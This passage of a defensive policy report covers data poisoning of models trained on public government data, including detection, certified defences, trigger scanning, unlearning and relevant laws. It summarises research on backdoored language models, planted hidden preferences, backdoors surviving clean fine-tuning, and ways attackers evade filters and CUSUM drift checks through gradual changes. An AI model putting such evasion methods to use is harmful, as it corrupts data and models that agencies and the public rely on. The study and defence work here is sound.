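where ε is the poison rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real, f has to be about as small as εd. That allows one false alarm per 840 clean records in the government dataset, but only one per 420,000 in the web corpus.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a test with a proven limit on how much poison it misses. The researchers relied on experiments to estimate its rate of false alarms. Even a low rate could overwhelm reviewers of a very large corpus.

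The developer of a web corpus can delete every flagged record without reviewing it, because this would remove only 1% of the text. Doing the same with a government table is riskier, because the deleted records may describe large floods or rare diseases of which the model has few other examples.

Curated government datasets are among the best places to use poisoning detectors, provided that people review the flagged records. The agency is better placed to do this than the developer, because it may still have the inspector's form and photographs, while the developer has only the row in the table. The agency could run the detector before releasing the table, or developers could send the agency their lists of suspicious records.

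AI agents are not yet a dependable substitute for human reviewers. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI research agents on tasks where they could come across a poisoned dataset. The agents flagged the poisoning in 6% of 450 runs, and in 7.1% of the runs in which they retrieved the dataset. Telling the agents to be more critical made the attack succeed less often but did not make them more likely to report it. Agents might do better with a short list of suspicious records and access to the original forms, but the experiment did not test this.

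Adding a second detector with the same error rates, and flagging only records that fail both checks, would cut the false alarms in the web corpus from a million to 10,000 and still catch about 226 of the 250 poisoned records. This assumes the detectors make unrelated mistakes, but two outlier tests would probably flag many of the same genuine large floods.

Reviewers can also check records at random, which requires no assumptions about what poison looks like. The chance of finding at least one poisoned record among m random ones is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If 250 of 200,000 records are poisoned, reviewers who check 2,400 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would find about three on average, enough to reveal the attack but not to remove it. Checking a similar number of records that the detector had flagged would find 237 poisoned records.

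The 13 poisoned records that the detector misses are probably too few for the simple backdoor to work, since it failed with 100. But an attacker who expected the detector could plant 5,000, and the detector would miss 250 of them. Having to plant 20 times as many records may be enough to stop someone who has to steal a password to change each one, but not someone who can submit comments automatically.

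### When the defender knows the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter works when the defender knows exactly what to look for. They used fine-tuning datasets of short questions and answers. The text looked harmless, but models trained on it developed a preference for a subject the researchers had chosen: the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. To measure this preference, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion, president or leader, and counted how often it named the chosen subject.

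The defender had one of two levels of knowledge. A "basic" defender suspected poisoning but did not know the method or the subject. An "oracle" defender knew both, which real defenders rarely do. The table shows averages over four models and four subjects. Models trained on clean data named the subject in only 0.25% of answers.

| Defence | Answers naming the chosen subject | Share of the effect that remained |
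|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of records at random, for comparison | 55.7% | 100% |
| Filtering by word frequency, basic | 51.6% | 93% |
| Filtering by word frequency, oracle | 52.8% | 95% |
| Filtering by a language model, basic | 53.3% | 96% |
| Filtering by a language model, oracle | 47.7% | 86% |
| Having a language model rewrite every answer | 35.9% | 64% |

None of the four filters found more than 6% of the poisoned records. They flagged clean records at about the same rate, so they were hardly better than chance. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned record in a standard backdoor dataset, so they do work on cruder attacks.

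The researchers tried five more defences on one of the models, for a total of 11 including random removal. The model still named the chosen subject in 36–78% of answers after filtering with spectral signatures, and in 32–76% after filtering with an isolation forest. The most successful of the five was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other three subjects in 34–56% of answers.

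This is strong evidence that filtering alone can't guarantee a clean dataset, but the attacker had an advantage because the main datasets contained only poisoned records. Methods that look for a small unusual group therefore had no clean majority to compare it with. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean records, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned records rather than their number, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. They did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

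An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data. That would be difficult if a ministry used its own published guidance, but easier if it bought a ready-made set of questions and answers from a contractor. In that case, knowing who wrote the data might protect the ministry better than any filter. The researchers also recommend inspecting the finished model.

### Telling drift from attack

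When data changes, someone has to decide whether the cause is a change in the world, known as drift, or an attack. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

Many abrupt changes in data have harmless causes. The guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, which would change every figure at once. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes the same difficulty with data that satellites send back about their own condition. Engineers at the European Space Operations Centre helped identify poisoning of this data as a major threat, but new command sequences or a new mission phase can also change the readings.

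A patient attacker can evade a rule that flags only sudden changes. Suppose genuine flood claims stay level and the agency investigates whenever the average claim changes by more than 5% in a month. An attacker who raises the average by 1% a month never triggers an investigation, but after two years the average is 27% too high.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is designed to catch small changes that add up. Each month, it updates a running total:

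Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the month's percentage change and k is an allowance for normal growth. If k is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 5, the test catches an attacker who adds 1% a month in the eleventh month, when the average is already almost 12% too high. It never catches an attacker who adds only 0.5% a month, even though the average is about 13% too high after two years. A lower k would catch this attacker but would also cause more false alarms when building costs really rise.

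In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested a CUSUM check in simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot. Their models learned to predict the result of each action. The attacker altered a limited share of the training records but kept the changes close to the model's ordinary prediction errors. The altered records evaded both the CUSUM check and a filter for large errors, and the models' performance fell substantially. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's design and parameters, and the researchers had not adapted the checks to this attack, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

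The flood agency could compare each new table with a fixed copy from two years earlier instead of last month's. This would make a rise of 27% obvious, but inflation in building costs could produce the same rise. To tell poisoning from inflation, the agency would need evidence the attacker could not have altered, such as builders' invoices for a random sample of the claims.

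## Limiting the harm from poisoned records that get through

Signatures and screening will not stop every poisoned record, so a developer also needs training methods that limit the effect of a few false records, and a plan for repairing a poisoned model.

### Medians and trimmed losses

A single record can move an average by any amount. The four false claims of $110,000 raised the small flood district's average to about $26,670 but barely moved its median, and making them larger would not move the median any further.

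A trimmed loss protects models with many parameters in a similar way. The developer guesses how many records might be false and trains the model on the full dataset. The developer then discards that number of records, choosing those with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest, repeating the process until the same records are discarded each time. In the flood district, the first fit gives $26,670. The four false claims are furthest from that figure, so they are discarded and the second fit gives $10,000. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence of this type, called TRIM, in the same paper as their attack on warfarin dosing. Like outlier detection, trimming can discard records of genuine large floods and miss false values that look ordinary.

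Another option is to split the 24 claims into 12 pairs, average each pair, and take the median of the 12 averages. Four false claims can spoil at most four pairs, so the median still falls within the range of the eight sound averages. The same idea works for models that sort cases into categories. The developer trains one model on each group of records and uses their most common prediction.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

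In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) turned this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the disaster agency has 200,000 property records and wants to classify homes as low, medium or high risk. A program hashes each record, divides the hash by 250 and uses the remainder to assign the record to one of 250 parts, each with about 800 records. The agency trains a separate model on each part. All 250 models then vote on each new home, and the home gets the category with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

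The hash depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing a record changes only one part. If the agency assigned records by row number instead, inserting one row at the top of the table would push every later row into a different part and could change all 250 models. The agency also has to sort the records within each part and fix the random numbers used in training, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

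Suppose 180 models vote "low", 50 vote "medium" and 20 vote "high". One added or removed record can change one vote at most. The worst it can do is turn a "low" into a "medium", which narrows the gap of 130 votes by two. After r changes, the gap is still at least 130 − 2r. With 64 changes, "low" wins by at least 116 to 114. With 65, the vote could be tied at 115 each. In general, the answer cannot change if the number of added or removed records is at most

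(n₁ − n₂)/2

rounded down, where n₁ and n₂ are the two highest vote counts. If the tie rule favours the runner-up, n₂ must be raised by one, which is why the guarantee here is 64 and not 65.

This holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the training method. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different part. The agency's guarantee therefore covers 32 altered records. The swap of flood claims between districts altered eight rows, so it would count as 16 changes.

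The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. A home that gets 130 votes for "low" and 115 for "medium" is protected against only seven changes. The guarantee means only that the vote would have had the same winner without the poison, so the answer can still be wrong. Levine and Feizi point out that several earlier guarantees covered a model's average accuracy rather than any particular prediction. A guarantee about the average is much less useful to a homeowner whose premium depends on one classification.

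### The cost in accuracy and computing

With k parts, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 added or removed records, so a larger guarantee requires more parts. But each model then learns from fewer records. Levine and Feizi's results show that how much this reduces accuracy depends heavily on the task's difficulty. The last column gives the number of added or removed records at which half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

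| Training data | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to recognize that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 pictures and right only half the time, produced a combined vote that was right 93% of the time. On the photographs and traffic signs, splitting the training data into more parts weakened the individual models so much that both accuracy and protection against poisoning fell.

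Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a harder task, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, while three models voting together were right 35.9% of the time and sixteen were right 18.3% of the time. Training sixteen models took less time than training one because each was smaller, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. They suggest estimating how many parts a dataset can be split into by dividing its size by the number of records one model needs to perform acceptably. If a flood model needs 800 records, the agency's 200,000 records can be split into 250 parts.

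Many government tables are about this size, and a simple model of a table trains in seconds. Pretraining 250 language models would be far more expensive, and every answer would require running all of them. Even with enough computing power, if a benefit rule appeared on only one web page, only one of the 250 models would be trained on it, and the vote would discard the rule whether it was true or false.

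Some government datasets are too small to split. Jagielski and colleagues trained their warfarin models on fewer than 500 patients. Splitting those patients into ten parts would have left fewer than 50 in each and could have guaranteed protection against at most five changes, but the attack used about 40 false records. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for small networks of linked records. With about ten parts, the method gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

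Voting can also help against attacks larger than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi tested a backdoor on a single model and on a group of sixteen voting models, which could guarantee protection against at most eight changes. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% of the time on the group. With 1,281 poisoned images, it worked 99% of the time on both.

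### Stronger guarantees

If an attacker can change only labels, the models can share more of the data. An agency might trust its satellite images, for example, but not the contractor who labelled them. Levine and Feizi's version for this case divides only the labels into parts. All the models use visual features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the small photographs was 89%, and half the answers withstood 392 changed labels.

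Other researchers have tried to get more protection from the same number of parts. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models, in a pattern that limits how many votes an attacker can change. Run-off voting adds a second round between the two leading answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) tested it on 20 copies of a small language model, each fine-tuned on its own part of the data. Run-off voting raised the share of prompts whose first token was guaranteed against five changes from 45% to 91%.

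Such gains may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, but the argument depends on an unproven conjecture.

The basic guarantee assumes that one bad record can always change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many changed labels it would take to change each vote. On the small photographs, the median correct answer was then guaranteed to withstand 219 changed labels when the data was split into ten parts, but only 173 when it was split into 1,000. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than any vote. The main results cover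 only changed labels and an idealised, infinitely wide neural network, but they cast doubt on the assumption that more parts always give more protection.

Ghitu and Wicker also showed that voting can protect the fine-tuning of a language model. They divided 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on each. Voting gave the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool. But answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

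### Tests of the finished model

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of training. If these records come from the same poisoned release, the model scores higher for repeating the false figures. The flood agency should therefore test its model on claims that staff have checked against inspectors' forms.

Even a clean test can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in agents, and their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard capability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, but a developer would need a clean model for comparison to notice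 the shift. An agency that has kept an older release of the data could train the clean model on that.

Testers can also question a model directly. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a hidden preference, the answers looked suspicious in 100% of tests, but a clean model's answers also looked suspicious in 30%. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one, whether or not the preference depended on a trigger.

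### Searching for triggers

Backdoor scanners look for the trigger itself. Hughes and colleagues assumed the defender knew which behaviour to worry about but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. They inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never found it.

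The search would be harder in practice than this result suggests, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. Testing each of 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model runs. If the trigger were a pair of those tokens, there would be 576 million candidates.

A candidate trigger that produces the bad behaviour wasn't necessarily planted. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers could remove most false positives by measuring how strongly each token suppressed the parts of the model responsible for its normal behaviour.

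Scanners of this kind cannot find poison that has no trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. For example, a chatbot that has learned a wrong condition for a benefit will give the wrong answer to anyone who asks about it. The best check is to ask the chatbot questions about the agency's own rules and compare its answers with ones that staff have verified.

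### Inspecting parameters and internal activity

The US intelligence community's research agency ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Statistical analysis of a model's parameters was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison. Reconstructing the trigger was slower but more successful, especially on larger models. The report describes traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for today's large language models. It also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a suspicious result does not prove sabotage.

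One team in the programme examined the internal activity of 40 language models. For each backdoor, the researchers took the model's average internal representation of inputs that activated it and subtracted the average for ordinary inputs. This gave a direction, v, which they used to score a new input with representation r as r · v. For the median backdoor, a randomly chosen input that activated it scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input 99.3% of the time.

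The researchers needed examples containing the trigger to compute v, so the method can check for a known backdoor but cannot find an unknown one. It was also less accurate, averaging 86.5%, for backdoors whose effect could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately.

### Whether clean training removes poison

Developers often fine-tune a model on data they trust, which can remove some of the effects of earlier poisoning. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed most of the slant towards one company. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that simple backdoors almost vanished, with success rates falling below 5% in two small models, but backdoors designed to last kept working after the same fine-tuning.

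The most effective backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived every later stage of clean training. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, so a developer who tested for it only then could have concluded that the model was safe. But in the largest model, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

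*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier evidence on fine-tuning as mixed. It cites work suggesting that training a model against its bad behaviour may instead teach it to recognise the trigger more precisely. Removing parts of the model is no more dependable. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

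### Unlearning and retraining

Once a developer knows which records were false, unlearning may take less computation than retraining. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), unlearning should ideally produce a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without those records. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, came fairly close with models that summarise documents. They looked for fine-tuning examples with unusually high influence, then adjusted the parameters to raise the loss on them. This restored 85.3% of the models' original behaviour on average, with between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for retraining. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the method restored 78–82%.

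Other tests are less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning worked varied greatly with the type of poisoning. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when 2,500 pictures were poisoned, but not when 5,000 were.

*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that if the developer has identified only some of the poisoned records before retraining, the rest will put the backdoor into the new model. Retraining on a snapshot from before the attack is therefore safer than retraining on the current data with the known poison deleted. A developer who used Deep Partition Aggregation can save work by retraining only the models whose parts of the data have changed.

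### A three-month-old alteration

Suppose the disaster agency pays flood victims half of their district's predicted claim in advance. On 10 June, an auditor finds that two amounts in the claims table do not match the inspectors' forms. An intruder used a stolen password on 10 March to swap four $4,000 claims in the small district with four $24,000 claims from a larger one. The small district's prediction rose from $10,000 to $14,000. The larger district's 40 claims had also averaged $10,000, and its prediction fell to $8,000.

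The agency first stops using the model. Staff go back to setting advances from inspectors' estimates, which is possible only if the agency still has enough people who know how. They copy the database and access logs before correcting anything, because a correction could destroy evidence.

Next, staff find out what changed. The agency signs a release on the first of each month, so they can compare the tables of 1 March and 1 June. Thirty existing rows differ. Twenty-two of the changes match the inspectors' forms, which leaves the eight altered rows. Staff also check every claim added since 1 March. The logs show that the intruder first used the password on 8 March, so the 1 March table should be clean. Without those logs, staff would have to check all 200 of its claims against the forms, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each.

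The agency then posts the hashes of its April, May and June releases with a warning and a corrected table. An insurer that kept a manifest finds that its pricing model was trained on the May table and retrains the model. The developer of a large language model would probably not retrain over eight rows among trillions of tokens, but should replace the file before its next training run.

Unlearning would be a poor choice for the agency's own model. Removing the influence of the eight altered rows would leave 16 claims in the small district, averaging $11,500, and 36 in the larger one, averaging about $8,440. Both predictions would still be wrong, because unlearning would not restore the genuine claims the intruder overwrote. Retraining on the 1 March table, plus the claims and corrections staff have verified since, takes less than a second and brings both predictions back to about $10,000.

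Replacing the model does not correct advances already paid. If 60 households in the small district received $7,000 instead of $5,000, the agency overpaid by $120,000. If 100 in the larger district received $4,000 instead of $5,000, it owes them $100,000. Staff also need to check whether anyone entered the advances in the claims table as repair costs. If so, the next model will learn from the old model's mistakes unless staff replace those entries with the real costs.

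## What standards and laws require of publishers and developers

In the flood example, the agency posted the hashes of its poisoned releases, and an insurer found the May table in its manifest. No US law clearly requires either step. Most documents that discuss data poisoning are advice or voluntary standards, and most laws on government data predate concern about poisoned models. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which puts its duties on developers, but the most relevant ones do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

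### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

The most detailed advice is the guidance that NSA published in May 2025 with two other US agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources and record the data's provenance.
2. Check hashes when storing or moving data.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
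4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase old drives securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in its summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, that none of these practices is specific to AI. Several mainly keep data private, which does little to protect a table that anyone can download. The practices that matter most for public data are provenance records, hashes and signatures.

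The guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. In a press release, NSA (2025) "encouraged" them to adopt it, so it is voluntary. A statistics office that publishes tables but runs no AI systems is outside the main audience.

In the first step, the guidance advises developers to "only use data from authoritative sources" where possible. It does not explain how to recognise such a source, or how the source can prove that its data is intact. A national statistics office is authoritative because it has a legal mandate to produce statistics, and it remains so even after an intruder has changed one of its tables. If the office doesn't digitally sign its tables, a developer can only follow the guidance's other advice and sign the dataset on arrival, including any false figures already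 in it.

Elsewhere, the agencies are more sceptical, calling decisions about which web domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". They prefer to look for agreement between many websites, but this does not help with a census.

The guidance also calls for the people who compile datasets to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Few statistical agencies could promise this, since they routinely revise their figures. The certificate for model developers is much easier to give because it covers only data they know to be compromised, so a developer who had never looked for poisoned records could sign it honestly.

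The agencies acknowledge they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering out malicious data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". That seems fair, given how badly filters did in the tests by Draganov and colleagues. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice looks weaker now, because extra clean text did little to stop a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Adding more genuine flood claims would still dilute a few false ones.

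### US laws on public data

Federal agencies have binding security duties under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which also covers systems that contractors run for them. A 2004 standard called FIPS 199 tells agencies to rate the harm that would follow if information lost its confidentiality (the wrong people read it), its integrity (somebody changed it without authority) or its availability (people could not get it). Each rating is low, moderate or high, for limited, serious or severe harm. The highest of the three sets the level for the whole system:

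system level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The integrity of public data can matter a great deal, even though the data has no confidentiality to protect. One of the standard's examples is a web server with public information, for which confidentiality is rated "not applicable" and integrity and availability are both rated moderate.

The level determines the minimum set of security controls. A moderate system needs tools that detect unauthorised changes to information, but a low one does not. If the disaster agency decided that a false figure in its flood table and a few days offline would each do only limited harm, it could do without these tools. Even at the moderate level, the agency chooses which information the tools monitor and could leave out its public tables. The control for public web content requires staff to check for information that should have stayed secret,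 but not for wrong figures.

These ratings depend on who the agency thinks will use the data. An official who rated the flood system in 2015 would probably have thought about homeowners and researchers reading the table, not about models training on it. The duties also cover only the agency's own systems, so they do not protect a copy on a university's server.

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, requires agencies to publish data in machine-readable form by default and to keep an inventory of their datasets. The inventory must include the date each dataset was last updated, but it need not list what changed. The date requirement would not have helped much with the relabelled veterans' dataset, whose modification date was already public.

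The Information Quality Act of 2000 deals more with errors. White House guidelines under the Act define integrity as protection from unauthorised access or revision. Agencies must also let affected people request corrections. A developer who found a false flood claim could file a request, and the agency should normally answer within 120 days. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act does not give anyone a legal right to correct information, so the developer probably could not sue if the agency refused.

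The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to give adequate notice when they start, substantially change or end a significant information product. A doctors' group relied partly on this duty in its 2025 lawsuit over health pages and datasets that agencies had taken down. The duty applies more clearly to the removal of a whole database than to a new heading on one column. Agencies also cannot give notice of changes they don't know about, and they may not know about a change made by an intruder.

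### NIST's profiles and the Genesis Mission

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives buyers and suppliers shared terms but creates no duties. For example, it distinguishes "availability poisoning", which makes a model perform worse overall, from targeted poisoning and backdoors. An agency could use these terms in a contract to specify which attacks a supplier has to test for.

NIST has also been drafting a profile that adapts its general security framework to AI. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI, the preliminary draft has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Protecting training data belongs in the first part. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. The framework is voluntary for companies.

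Another NIST project may affect agencies more. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Federal agencies already have to choose their controls from that catalogue, so an overlay on training data could make checks for poisoning part of their ordinary security reviews.

The Genesis Mission order binds the Department of Energy directly, and outside partners through their agreements with it. The department must plan for provenance tracking in the first datasets it selects, and take "risk-based" cybersecurity measures when it adds data from other agencies, universities and companies. Its platform must meet federal cybersecurity standards, and the department must vet outside users. Most of these terms govern who gets access and what they can take out. The order does not mention poisoning or require signed datasets. It also does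 not specify who would warn the 369 participating institutions if a shared dataset turned out to be false.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include models that help public authorities decide who receives essential benefits but usually not weather models.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data governance, requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*. This applies whether a clerk or an attacker caused the error. Developers also need procedures that cover how they collected the data and where it came from, as INNOQ's *Article 10* sets out.

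The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or any pretrained components. It also requires developers to deal with feedback loops, such as the one in the fraud inspection example.

Articles 10 and 15 overlap because people cannot always tell an attack from an accident. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons, and that either kind of cause can affect the training data. Article 15 describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties". Someone with a stolen password clearly fits that description, but a contractor's employee who misuses normal editing rights may not. An official who relabels a column on a minister's orders does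 not fit, although Article 10 could still apply if the new label made the data wrong for its purpose.

Both articles bind the system's provider, usually its developer. A statistics office has no duties under them when someone else trains a model on its tables, but a ministry that trains its own benefits model is both publisher and provider, so the articles bind it.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including benefits decisions. It set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

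Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the exemption for systems meant for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030. A ministry that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before either article applies.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that began to apply in August 2025. Their developers must publish a summary of their training content. Under Article 55, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These rules do not specifically require developers to check the signature or hash of each source.

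### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, builds on the code and has the same structure of 13 principles. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A regulator or customer can require an organisation to follow the standard, although national adoption does not make it law.

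According to the ETSI standard, developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". The standard therefore requires them to document where they got their public training data, how they got it and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the web address and download time, so that developers who hear of an attack can check whether it affected their training data.

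A hash would identify the exact version of a table, but the standard requires hashes only for model components that developers share with others, not for datasets. The standard also defines poisoning as introducing malicious data, which, read literally, excludes deleting genuine records.

The ETSI standard gives some duties to "data custodians", who control access to an AI system's data and are responsible for its integrity. They have to keep an inventory of their data, authenticate it and manage its versions. ETSI mentions public databases as a possible source of the data. It is unclear whether a statistics office becomes a custodian when a developer it has never heard of trains a model on its tables. If it does, the office may have duties under the standard without knowing it.

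### The Government Accountability Office's assessment

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Its assessment *AI and Cybersecurity*, released on 20 November 2026, is mainly about attackers who use AI and defenders who use it against them, and the summary does not mention data poisoning.

The experts GAO consulted did raise related problems, including poor data quality, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing. GAO lists 16 policy options, among them harmonising security requirements and improving the exchange of information about threats. Another is to keep a fallback for critical cybersecurity work in case an AI system fails, much as the flood agency went back to inspectors' estimates. GAO presents the options as alternatives that nobody has to adopt.

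An earlier GAO report dealt with poisoning more directly. It found that large general-purpose models are especially susceptible when developers scrape their training data from public sources, according to MLex's *US GAO releases report on generative AI training, development, deployment considerations*.

### Who has to do what

In the table, "user" means an organisation that deploys a finished model, such as an agency that buys a chatbot. "Standard" means that ETSI's voluntary standard includes or recommends the duty.

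| Task | Publisher | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect data from unauthorised changes | Binding for US federal agencies, depending on the system's level | Binding for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027; otherwise mostly advice | Binding for US federal agencies' own systems |
| Record where data came from | Advice | Binding for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027; standard | Advice to ask the developer |
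| Sign datasets | **Gap:** advice only | **Gap:** advice only | Advice to check suppliers' assurances |
| Log revisions | **Gap:** US agencies must give update dates and notice of some major changes, but no full log | Standard, as an audit trail | Standard, for actions within the AI system |
| Look for poisoned records | No specific duty | Binding for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027, "where appropriate" | Standard recommends watching for signs in the model's behaviour |
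| Warn others after tampering | **Gap:** no general duty to tell developers | Standard, for threats the developer cannot fix | Standard, by passing those warnings to the people who use the system |

Publishers must report some attacks, but usually to other officials. US federal agencies report security incidents to CISA and tell Congress about major ones within seven days. Neither duty requires them to tell data users, such as an insurer that has downloaded a false flood table.

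The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive comes closer. National laws that implement it require central government bodies to tell the recipients of their services, "where appropriate", about serious incidents likely to disrupt those services. A developer who downloaded a table anonymously might count as a recipient, but a false figure does not obviously disrupt the service, since the download still works.

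### Whether to make these duties binding

The strongest reason to require signatures and logs by law is that publishers pay for them, while developers and the people affected by their models get most of the benefit. An agency with a tight budget has little reason to spend money on protecting models it has never heard of. Yet one signature from the agency would save every developer who used a table from having to look for changes separately.

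Advice alone has had little visible effect on publishers. Eighteen months after NSA and its partners recommended signing data, no large national portal appears to do so routinely. Publishers have not been much better at logging voluntarily, as Freilich and Kesselheim's study of US health datasets showed.

The most common objection to new duties of this kind is their cost, which depends heavily on how much work people have to do by hand. An agency that updates 2,000 tables monthly would make 24,000 releases a year. Signing them all would take about 33 hours of computer time at five seconds each, the slower end of the range for Rusev and colleagues' prototype. Having an employee spend ten minutes approving each release would take 4,000 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs.

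Signing data automatically takes little effort but leaves the signing key more exposed to intruders, while requiring two people to approve each signature takes longer. A day's delay would hardly matter for a yearly table of flood claims, but it would make hourly air-quality readings useless to anyone deciding whether to go outside. A law could allow automatic signatures for routine readings and require human approval only when an agency changes figures it has already published.

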